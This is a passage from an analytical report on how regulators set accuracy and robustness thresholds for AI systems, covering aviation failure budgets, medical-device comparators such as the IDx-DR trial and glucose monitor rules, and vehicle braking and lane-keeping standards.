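The case study also mixes up its units. The limit is per hour, but the sampling tools estimate the chance that a disturbed image produces a wrong answer. At ten images a second, a chance of $10^{-9}$ per image is $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, or 36,000 times the limit if every error counts as a failure. Levy and Perl present the case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate, so it shows how the paperwork would be done but not whether any braking system would pass.

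### Objections and replies

Critics can say that the limit is falsely precise. Levy and Perl describe $10^{-9}$ as the product of decades of expert deliberation, but on the FAA's account it began as a rough estimate divided by 100, a number of catastrophic conditions chosen for convenience. If the British authority had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit would be $10^{-10}$. The FAA replies that the figure has worked. This is a good defence of its use in aircraft, where it came with redundancy, the single-failure rule and thorough accident investigation, but a poor reason to apply it to a car's camera. The FAA itself says that nobody should apply its numbers without the guidance around them. Levy and Perl partly concede the point, noting that fields such as emergency triage have no accident record from which to derive a limit, and they call for public deliberation to produce one.

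A deeper objection is that a failure probability means little when nobody knows how often each kind of input will occur. The FAA already exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their likelihood. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A camera on a city street arguably belongs in the same category. Defenders respond by narrowing the domain until its contents are predictable, which is the purpose of $\varepsilon$ in the two-stage proposal. This is plausible for a runway approach at a known airport, but on a street the difficulty becomes choosing $\varepsilon$. Levy and Perl admit that a bad choice would mean certifying compliance with "a flawed metric", and that random sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. It is also unclear whether any feasible amount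 of testing could confirm rates this low.

Failure budgets also don't cover attacks, which aren't random. If a sticker on a road sign makes the network misclassify the sign every time, the failure rate depends on how many people put up stickers. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate, and the first issue of the joint aviation standard leaves out information security. The JRC reports that the EU has little experience estimating the residual risk from attacks on automated vehicles. The usual reply is that separate security rules handle attacks. A regulator who adopts a failure budget therefore still needs another limit for adversarial perturbations.

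The method can also keep out systems that would save lives. If human operators cause a fatal accident once in 100,000 hours and an AI would do so once in a million, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour excludes the AI and leaves the more dangerous humans in place. Levy and Perl acknowledge a similar problem, that cautious statistical bounds may lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. One possible answer comes from aviation, where the strict limit applies to functions whose failure can bring down an aircraft, while collision avoidance is judged by how much it reduces danger. A system that leaves 18% of collisions would be intolerable as an autopilot, but it can be acceptable as an extra layer of protection because pilots and air traffic controllers are also working to prevent collisions.

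## Limits derived from clinicians or existing devices, as in medical diagnosis

Medical regulators usually judge a diagnostic system against a comparator, which is the human, device or method whose performance the AI has to reach. They do this because patients are already exposed to the errors of current practice. If clinicians miss 15 of every 100 cancers, and a system misses 15 or fewer among the same kinds of patients and scans, adopting it adds no net risk. The regulator doesn't need to decide how many missed cancers are tolerable. Unlike a limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, this standard can be tested with hundreds of cases, which a company can collect in months.

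A limit based on the performance of clinicians or an existing device also changes with the conditions. Suppose that blurred scans lower clinicians' sensitivity from 85% to 70% and a system's from 88% to 75%. A fixed minimum of 80%, or a rule allowing a loss of at most 3 percentage points, would bar the system from reading blurred scans. Yet on those scans it finds five more of every 100 cancers than the clinicians who would otherwise read them.

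The argument concerns only the net effect on patients. A system and a group of clinicians may each miss 15 cancers in 100 but not the same 15, so switching to the system would harm some patients and help others. Few people would object if chance decided who was harmed. But if the new misses fell mostly on one hospital's patients or one ethnic group, that group would bear more risk even though the total was unchanged. The system therefore has to do as well as clinicians within each group, as well as overall.

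### Superiority, non-inferiority and substantial equivalence

A superiority test requires the AI to beat the comparator. A non-inferiority test lets it be worse by no more than a margin $m$. If $c$ is the comparator's performance and $L$ is the lower confidence bound on the AI's, the AI passes when

$$L > c - m$$

If clinicians reach 85% sensitivity and the margin $m$ is 5 points, the lower confidence bound on the AI's sensitivity must exceed 80%. A system that finds 176 of 200 cancers has 88% sensitivity, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 84%, so it passes. A system that finds 22 of 25 also has 88% sensitivity, but its lower bound is about 77%, so it fails. Superiority is the same test with $m = 0$, which requires a lower bound above 85%, so neither system shows superiority.

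Those bounds come from the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable for samples as small as 25. An exact calculation puts the second bound nearer 72%. The choice of method can also change the result: if 23 of 25 cancers are found, the bound is 83% by the approximation, which passes, but 77% by the exact method, which fails. A rule therefore has to specify both the calculation method and the confidence level.

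The example also treats the clinicians' 85% as exact. If it came from 200 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It is sounder to test the clinicians and the system on the same cases and put a confidence bound on the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard batch would then lower both.

The margin is harder to justify than the arithmetic. In drug trials, statisticians start from the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo and let the new drug lose only part of it, often no more than half. Diagnosis has no obvious placebo, so the margin has to come from a judgement about what patients get in return for the extra missed cases, such as better access to testing. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If half of 1,000 people with eye disease see specialists who detect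 85% of cases, the specialists find 425. A device in family doctors' offices that detects 80% and reaches 800 of those people finds 640. A 5-point margin then seems to benefit patients, provided that the device does reach more of them, which an accuracy trial cannot establish.

Narrower margins require larger and more expensive studies, which gives developers a reason to prefer wider ones. A system exactly as good as the clinicians needs a little over 300 diseased cases to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cases to more than 1,200. If one patient in ten has the disease, the developer has to recruit over 12,000 people to find that many cases.

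Most American medical devices reach the market through a legal test called substantial equivalence. The manufacturer shows the FDA that its product has the same intended use as a device already legally on sale, called a "predicate", and is as safe and effective. The law doesn't require a margin fixed in advance for this comparison. If a new type of device has no predicate, the manufacturer can request a "De Novo" classification, in which the FDA sets conditions called special controls. The new device can then serve as the predicate for later ones.

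### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system allowed to diagnose without a clinician reviewing the image. It identifies people with more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The developer, IDx, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints, statistics and design.

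The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the system's answers. Those grades were the reference standard, the answers counted as correct.

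The protocol set two figures for sensitivity and two for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. For each measure, the trial had to show statistically that the system performed better than the lower figure. The planners assumed the higher figure when they calculated how many patients they needed.

| Measure | Figure to rule out | Planned level | Result | 95% interval |
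|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The paper reports that the system exceeded "superiority endpoints" of 85% and 82.5%. Its scores were above both figures, but the lower confidence bound for sensitivity was 81.8%. Under a rule like the one for the scan classifier, where the lower bound has to clear the limit, IDx-DR passed a limit of 75% but would have failed one of 85%. This weakens the trial as a precedent for an 85% threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the figures reflected both regulatory requirements and "anticipated enrollment numbers", so they depended partly on the expected size of the trial.

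Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 had no usable comparison. For 40 of them, the reading centre's grade was missing. Assuming that the system was wrong about all 40 lowers its sensitivity to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above 75%. For the other 33, the system reported that the photographs were too poor to judge, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would give a sensitivity of 83% (173 of 208), although a practice that refers such patients to a specialist would not miss them. Among the people without a usable comparison, 48% had cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of the others, and 47% were Black, compared with 28% of the others, although the paper reports no significant difference by race.

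The trial also gives a rare measurement of how far performance falls outside the laboratory. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a standard set of images, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to new conditions, such as photographs taken by novices and a patient sample with less selection bias than in laboratory studies. They attribute another part to a stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did. A rule allowing a drop of at most 3 points from the laboratory score would therefore have rejected IDx-DR partly because the reference standard was stricter.

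Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or site on sensitivity. The ten sites had 198 diseased patients in total, about 20 each, so the trial could have detected only a very large gap between sites. Every site used the same camera model for the system, so the trial could not test robustness to a different camera.

### Triage software and glucose monitors

Radiology triage software moves urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list. It has lighter requirements than IDx-DR because a radiologist still reads every scan. The federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, sets no pass mark but requires manufacturers to report diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty and to break the results down by relevant factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

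In practice, manufacturers' clearance summaries commonly state a performance goal of 80%, which the lower confidence bounds for both sensitivity and specificity must exceed. A typical product comfortably exceeds this goal. *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, gives the figures for BriefCase, which flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On 139 X-rays with the condition and 480 without, its sensitivity was 94.2% (lower bound 89.9%) and its specificity was 90.8% (lower bound 88.1%).

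A goal of 80% would be alarming for a system that worked alone, because it would let the system miss nearly one emergency in five. For triage, the baseline is reading scans in order of arrival. A missed case stays in the queue, though it may wait longer because flagged scans move ahead of it.

The FDA has gone furthest in writing limits into law for a device that need not contain any AI. An integrated continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the body that sends readings to other devices, including insulin pumps that act on them automatically. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) turned the conditions that it had set for one product, the Dexcom G6, in 2018 into a regulation for the whole type, 21 CFR 862.1355. A clinical study has to compare the sensor with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the lower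 one-sided 95% confidence bound on the share of readings close to the laboratory value must exceed these levels:

| Sensor reading | Close to the laboratory value | Not far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, the bound on the share of readings within 20% of the true level must exceed 87%. Together, the limits allow frequent small errors but very few large ones. If a patient's true level is 100, nearly three in ten readings may fall outside 85 to 115, but fewer than one in 100 may fall outside 60 to 140.

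The regulation is close to the complete threshold described at the start, with a metric, a limit, a test and a level of confidence. A monitor that misses a limit falls outside the category, and its maker then faces the FDA's most demanding approval route. Several conditions concern robustness directly. The sensor must stay accurate for as long as the patient wears it and in the presence of foods and medicines that could interfere with it. The manufacturer must show similar accuracy in children or justify the lack of such data, and the label must give separate results for each place on the body where patients insert the sensor.

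Two of its limits differ in allowing no exceptions. When the sensor reads below 70, the laboratory value may never be above 180, and when the sensor reads above 180, the laboratory value may never be below 70. Such an error could lead a patient to take sugar when their glucose is already high, or insulin when it is already low. But because these two limits have no confidence requirement, they favour small studies. A sensor that makes this error once in 10,000 readings has a 90% chance of passing a study of 1,000 readings and only a 14% chance of passing one of 20,000.

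The FDA's order lists the risks that the limits address but does not explain how the agency chose 70%, 87% or the other figures. The precedent shows that an agency can write confidence bounds into binding law for a medical device, but it is less help to a regulator who has to choose the figures for an AI system. Glucose also has an accepted laboratory measurement, whereas the reference standard for many diagnoses is a panel of experts who may disagree.

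### FDA, EU and UK policy in 2026

No general rule in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom sets a minimum accuracy or robustness for medical AI. The most detailed American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025 with an appendix on validating performance. It recommends that test data represent the intended patients and that manufacturers report results for relevant subgroups. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists bias and data quality among the draft's main concerns. The document is still a draft, and its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA put finalising it among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

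The FDA is considering a new way to use clinicians as a comparator for generative AI. In August, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that generate text or other content (FDA, 2026). The paper includes a "competency-based approach", which the agency describes as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*). According to the law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026), a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then confirmed in clinical use, and expectations would rise with its autonomy and the clinical importance of its task. The paper is not guidance (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026), and MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in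 a regulated way.

Credentials work for doctors because a person who can answer an examiner's questions can usually handle the same problem in different words, but that inference is weaker for AI. Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit, said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that AI has become very good at scoring 100% on multiple-choice medical tests, but that no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary". A competency test for AI would therefore need deliberate perturbations, such as missing facts, irrelevant details or poor images, which tests for doctors can largely omit.

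In October 2025, a manufacturer of radiology AI petitioned the FDA to exempt some products in four device categories from having to show substantial equivalence before sale, in exchange for additional special controls. In comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology argued for accrediting the hospitals and practices that use such software, so that each site would have a programme for checking its models before and after deployment. Accreditation would cover local scanners and patients that no manufacturer's study includes, but it would move much of the burden of proof from the seller to the user.

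In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation that weighs a device's benefits and risks against the state of the art. A manufacturer may use data from an equivalent device if the two are so similar technically, biologically and clinically that their safety and performance would not differ in a clinically significant way. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity for diagnostic systems, and the AI Act's duties for medical devices do not yet apply. The United Kingdom still relies on its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which also set no general figure. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026.

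Binding requirements to test across scanners, sites or patient groups are therefore piecemeal. In the US, triage software must come with results broken down by imaging equipment where relevant, and glucose monitors must come with data on children or a reason for its absence. EU and UK law requires evidence that fits the intended use, but leaves the manufacturer and its assessor to decide how many hospitals or machines are enough. None of these regimes has a general rule that a system must reach a stated level of performance on every scanner or in every group. A system can meet its overall goal and perform much worse at one hospital, as the scan classifier did, without breaching a numerical limit.

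### Which clinicians, and which predicate

Requiring a device to be "as good as a doctor" can set very different limits, depending on which study of doctors is used. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies of board-certified ophthalmologists who examined patients for retinopathy, judged by the same grading scale as IDx-DR. The ophthalmologists' average sensitivity was 33%, 34% and 73%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the minimum sensitivity for a device would be 28%, 29% or 68%, so a company free to choose its comparator could defend a device that misses seven in ten cases.

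Trials of retinopathy systems largely avoid this by using a reading centre as the reference standard and a fixed percentage as the goal. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, also using a multi-expert reading centre. A shared reference makes products easier to compare. But these trials don't compare the device with practising doctors, so they don't directly test the claim that it adds no net risk, and someone has to choose the percentage on other grounds.

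Comparing each new device with the last can also let performance decline over time, a problem statisticians call "biocreep" in drug trials. If each device may be 5 points worse than its predecessor, sensitivity can fall from 85% to 80%, 75% and then 70% in three generations, with every device approved. The confidence requirement slows this decline, because a device whose true sensitivity is 80% has only about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires its lower confidence bound to exceed 80%. Small losses can still accumulate, and companies don't publicise the versions that failed.

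The successor to IDx-DR shows how such a chain begins. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, which uses a cheaper, handheld camera. It takes one picture of each eye where its "predicate" took two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The developer ran a new trial at eight primary care sites in 2023, with the FDA's input on the endpoints, rather than relying only on the device's resemblance to its predicate. A new trial prevents drift if it keeps the limits set for the original device, but not if the limit is the previous device's score minus a margin. The glucose regulation has the simplest protection, since its percentages apply to every later monitor, however weak the predicate. Paul and Nandy's floor would protect a provider's declared baseline in the same way. However, neither a fixed floor nor the performance of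 an unaided doctor rises when technology improves.

### When the AI is better than the doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, outperformed generalist physicians by a wide margin. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the result. MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask and which tests to order. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the evaluation. The AI or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers questions and returns test results from the full case record, and invents a realistic result if the record has none. Another program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

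EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

If regulators applied a 5-point margin to the complex cases, a new system would have to show at least 31% accuracy. A system that scored 40% on all 304 cases would have a lower bound of about 35% and would pass, although it would diagnose fewer than half as many cases correctly as MAI-DxO. The human baseline also depends on how the physicians are tested. Taking away their references would lower the limit from 31% to 17%. An earlier preprint of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported 20% accuracy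 for the physicians, which would have set the limit at 15%.

The physicians in the study worked alone, without the specialists to whom a hospital would normally send such difficult cases. Journals also choose these cases because they are unusual. On the emergency cases, the gap shrank from 47 points to 33, so a comparator for ordinary practice would be higher than one drawn from the journal. The study did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The advantage extends beyond simulations, however. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

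A regulator could make the best available AI the comparator. With the same 5-point margin, the limit on the complex cases would rise from 31% to 78%. This would stop companies from selling much weaker systems just because physicians score low, but it would also reject a system that scored 70%, nearly twice the physicians' rate, even for a clinic with no access to anything better. A narrower rule, which seems to follow from the original argument about net risk, would compare each system with the care its patients would otherwise receive. The comparator would be the doctor alone in a clinic without AI, and doctors using their current system in a hospital that already has a strong one. In that hospital, a new product that only matched an unaided physician would leave patients worse off.

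## Fixed pass-or-fail tests for vehicles

Car regulators usually write the test into the rule. For example, a car drives towards a dummy at a set speed and passes if it stops without touching the dummy. The regulator doesn't have to state a tolerable number of deaths, as in aviation, or decide which doctors to compare the system with, as in medicine. It still has to choose the speed, but it can defend that choice with evidence of what cars can do and where people die.

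The best argument for fixed tests is that they are easier to enforce. A regulator who has to judge a manufacturer's own case for safety depends on the manufacturer's data and needs staff who understand its software. With a track test, the regulator can buy a car from a dealer and test it on a hired track. The result doesn't depend on whether the car detects pedestrians by camera or radar, or on how well its engineers argue that it is safe. The test uses the same pedestrian dummy and the same speed for a start-up as for Toyota, and another laboratory can repeat it if the company disputes the result.

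US law more or less requires fixed pass-or-fail tests. As NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains, vehicle safety standards must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, and US courts have enforced these conditions since the 1970s. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so an engineer has to be able to apply the rule without asking the agency what it means. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade association for carmakers, wants to keep it that way. It urged NHTSA to seek clear requirements that the agency can verify in the UN's new rules on automated driving, which rely heavily on audited safety arguments. The association is also suing NHTSA over a fixed test, but given its support for clear requirements, its objection is to how strict that test is.

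### The American braking standard

The disputed rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The system warns the driver of an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake or brakes too weakly. The standard doesn't require a particular technology, but the software that recognises cars and people in camera images is usually a neural network. In practice, this makes FMVSS 127 one of the few binding robustness tests for AI anywhere.

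The system has to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. NHTSA tests it on a track over a narrower range:

| Test | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
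| Car ahead braking, 12 to 40 m in front | Both cars at 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and dark |

The car must not touch the dummy in any of these tests. "Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the car must pass with both low and high beams. Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test, about a quarter of the braking in a hard stop.

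NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and about 4,100 pedestrians died after the front of a light vehicle hit them, so 362 is about 6% of those deaths. The share is small partly because most new cars would have had some form of automatic braking anyway. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised it in 2016, and IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reported in December that they had fitted it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

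But the voluntary commitment covers only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h. Darkness matters even more, since NHTSA found that 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, and a camera that recognises people well at noon may not do so at night. A rule requiring only that vehicles have a braking system would not have revealed this loss of performance.

### The dispute over "no contact"

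Carmakers object mainly to the requirement that the car never touch the dummy. In petitions after the rule came out, the Alliance argued that NHTSA had not shown that the whole fleet could comply. In the agency's 2020 research, no vehicle met all the requirements. In its tests of 2023 models, one vehicle avoided hitting the car ahead at every speed and in every scenario, but not on every run in the hardest condition. The Alliance also pointed out that the time at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's own tests at up to 40 km/h. At 80 km/h, a car travels 3.3 m in that time, so a manufacturer would have to design the car to stop several metres short of the dummy to be confident of passing.

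The petitioners proposed two ways to loosen the limit. One would have allowed contact at up to 10 km/h, and the other would have passed a car that avoided the dummy in, for example, five of seven runs.

NHTSA's November 2024 notice under the same title rejected both. The agency replied that the law allows it to issue standards that force the development of technology, and that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every requirement. The car that came closest in 2023 sold for less than the market average, and its maker hadn't designed it to the new standard. Progress also looked fast. In IIHS tests that NHTSA cited, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% among 2023 models to 56% among 2024 models. NHTSA considers variation between cars of the same model the manufacturer's responsibility, as under any other safety standard.

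The argument about repeated runs exposes a gap in the standard. Suppose that a car hits the dummy once in every ten runs. Under the five-out-of-seven rule, it would pass about 97% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{7-k} \approx 0.97$$

Under FMVSS 127, NHTSA's rule for automatic emergency braking, a single contact is a failure, and there is no maximum number of test runs. A car that avoids the dummy 99% of the time has a 93% chance of passing seven runs and a 37% chance of passing 100. The failure rate a car can have and still be likely to pass therefore depends on how many times NHTSA tests it. The rule specifies test speeds to the kilometre per hour but, unlike the FDA's rule for glucose monitors, sets no statistical confidence requirement.

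#### Braking that the driver doesn't want

The second complaint is that a car tuned to avoid every test dummy will also brake for things that aren't there, or brake earlier than its driver wants. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, said NHTSA's decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

A car travelling at $v$ m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking at least $v/(2 \times 8)$ seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, which is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. A driver who swerves instead, moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s², needs about 0.9 seconds at either speed. An automatic braking system can therefore wait until swerving is no longer possible at 40 km/h, but at 80 km/h it has to brake half a second before that, when an attentive driver may be about to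 change lanes.

NHTSA points out that the standard requires only that a car not hit the dummy, and doesn't specify when or how hard it brakes. At 80 km/h, though, the no-contact requirement still sets a latest moment for braking. The agency has a better answer for speeds between 80 and 100 km/h, where the tests apply only when the driver is already braking, so the system adds force to braking that the driver has started.

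The two false-activation tests are a weak safeguard by comparison. If a car brakes wrongly at one steel plate in 1,000, two test runs over a plate have a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. A driver who crosses ten plates a week would experience it about once every two years. The standard tests whether the car brakes when it should in eight scenarios and over a wide range of speeds, but it tests for false braking in only two scenarios at one speed. A manufacturer that has to trade missed braking off against false braking will therefore favour braking. The standard also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

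#### The lawsuit and the 2026 proposal

The Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard on 17 January 2025. The new administration then began its own review, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. It was still on hold in April 2026, when Harris and colleagues described carmakers as "in limbo".

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers to 2032. It announced the proposal in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the change will take effect only if the agency adopts it after public comment. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, clarifies how far a test speed may deviate from the stated one, and adds a procedure for checking that a car detects its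 own malfunctions. NHTSA is also asking for data on practicability and on the dangers of unexpected braking, which could lead to a looser limit later.

The agency's stated reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results count against the agency's confidence in 2024, which was based partly on the IIHS results at 70 km/h, 10 km/h below the top speed for unaided braking. The preliminary tests do not show that the limit is unachievable, and carmakers had less reason to hurry while the lawsuit was on hold and the government was reviewing the rule.

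Safety campaigners see the extension as a favor to industry. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling it an "unnecessary delay". The group also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too. Their objection is reasonable, because if automatic braking isn't ready to stop an ordinary car for a pedestrian at night, a driverless car, which has no human to fall back on, needs at least as strict a test.

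### Turning a careful driver into numbers

A braking test covers a few seconds of driving. For a car that drives itself, the regulator also has to decide which crashes are the system's fault, since even a perfect driver cannot avoid a car that swerves in just ahead. UN Regulation 157, which the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom apply but the United States does not, addresses this more explicitly than any other vehicle rule. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. The original 2020 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

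The regulation requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it. Guidance in an appendix describes that driver as a short calculation. When another vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the driver goes through these steps:

1. The other vehicle's centre moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, which is further than vehicles normally wander.
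2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that it is cutting in.
3. The driver sees a danger if the two vehicles would collide within 2 seconds at their present speeds.
4. It takes another 0.75 seconds for braking to begin.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Most of these figures come from Japanese research on drivers. Suppose that the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, doing a steady 30 km/h, starts to move across. The distance between them shrinks by 8.3 m every second. The gradual build-up of braking costs about as much distance as a further 0.3 seconds of delay, so the gap that the driver needs at the first step is

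$$d \approx 8.3 \times (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 16.6\ \text{m}$$

If the gap is 18 m, the model driver slows to 30 km/h with more than a metre to spare, so the crash is preventable and a system that hits the other car fails. If the gap is 15 m, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 17 km/h, so the crash is unpreventable and a system that also hits it does not fail.

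The regulation's main text uses a simpler formula for the same situation. It applies from the later moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment, in seconds, is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. In the example, this comes to 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. The formula assumes gentler braking than the appendix does, at 6 m/s², but a much faster reaction, because the system has already had time to notice the other car moving.

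The imaginary driver in Regulation 157 is a comparator, like the clinicians in medical trials, but a company cannot pick a weak one because the regulation uses the same driver for every manufacturer. A simulation can classify thousands of cut-ins in an afternoon.

The model driver is a simplification, and which crashes count as preventable depends on its assumptions. A system that began braking only 0.3 seconds sooner than the model driver would also avoid the crash at 15 m. The guidance acknowledges that automated systems may prevent some crashes it classes as unpreventable, but the calculation does not require them to. The model driver also never anticipates a cut-in. A good human driver who sees a line of slow traffic in the next lane slows down before anyone moves across, and so never faces the 15 m gap at 60 km/h. The amended guidance offers a second model, developed at the JRC, that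 brakes gently at an earlier stage, so the same cut-in may count as preventable under one model but not the other.

### New rules in China and the United States

China has applied the same idea to a much wider range of vehicles. On 4 August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a human must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no human within its operating domain. It excludes automated parking. Manufacturers must run simulations and tests on closed sites and public roads.

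China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the benchmark is "a qualified and attentive human driver" performing the same task. A Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a predefined sequence that brings it to the safest state it can reach.

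China Daily describes this driver without giving a reaction time or braking rate, so test results depend heavily on the values testers choose. For example, reducing the delay in the UN model from 0.75 to 0.5 seconds would make the 15 m cut-in preventable. Two laboratories that assumed different delays for an attentive driver could therefore reach opposite results for the same vehicle on the same run. The ministry has said that it will improve testing methods for automated driving, so it may provide more detail.

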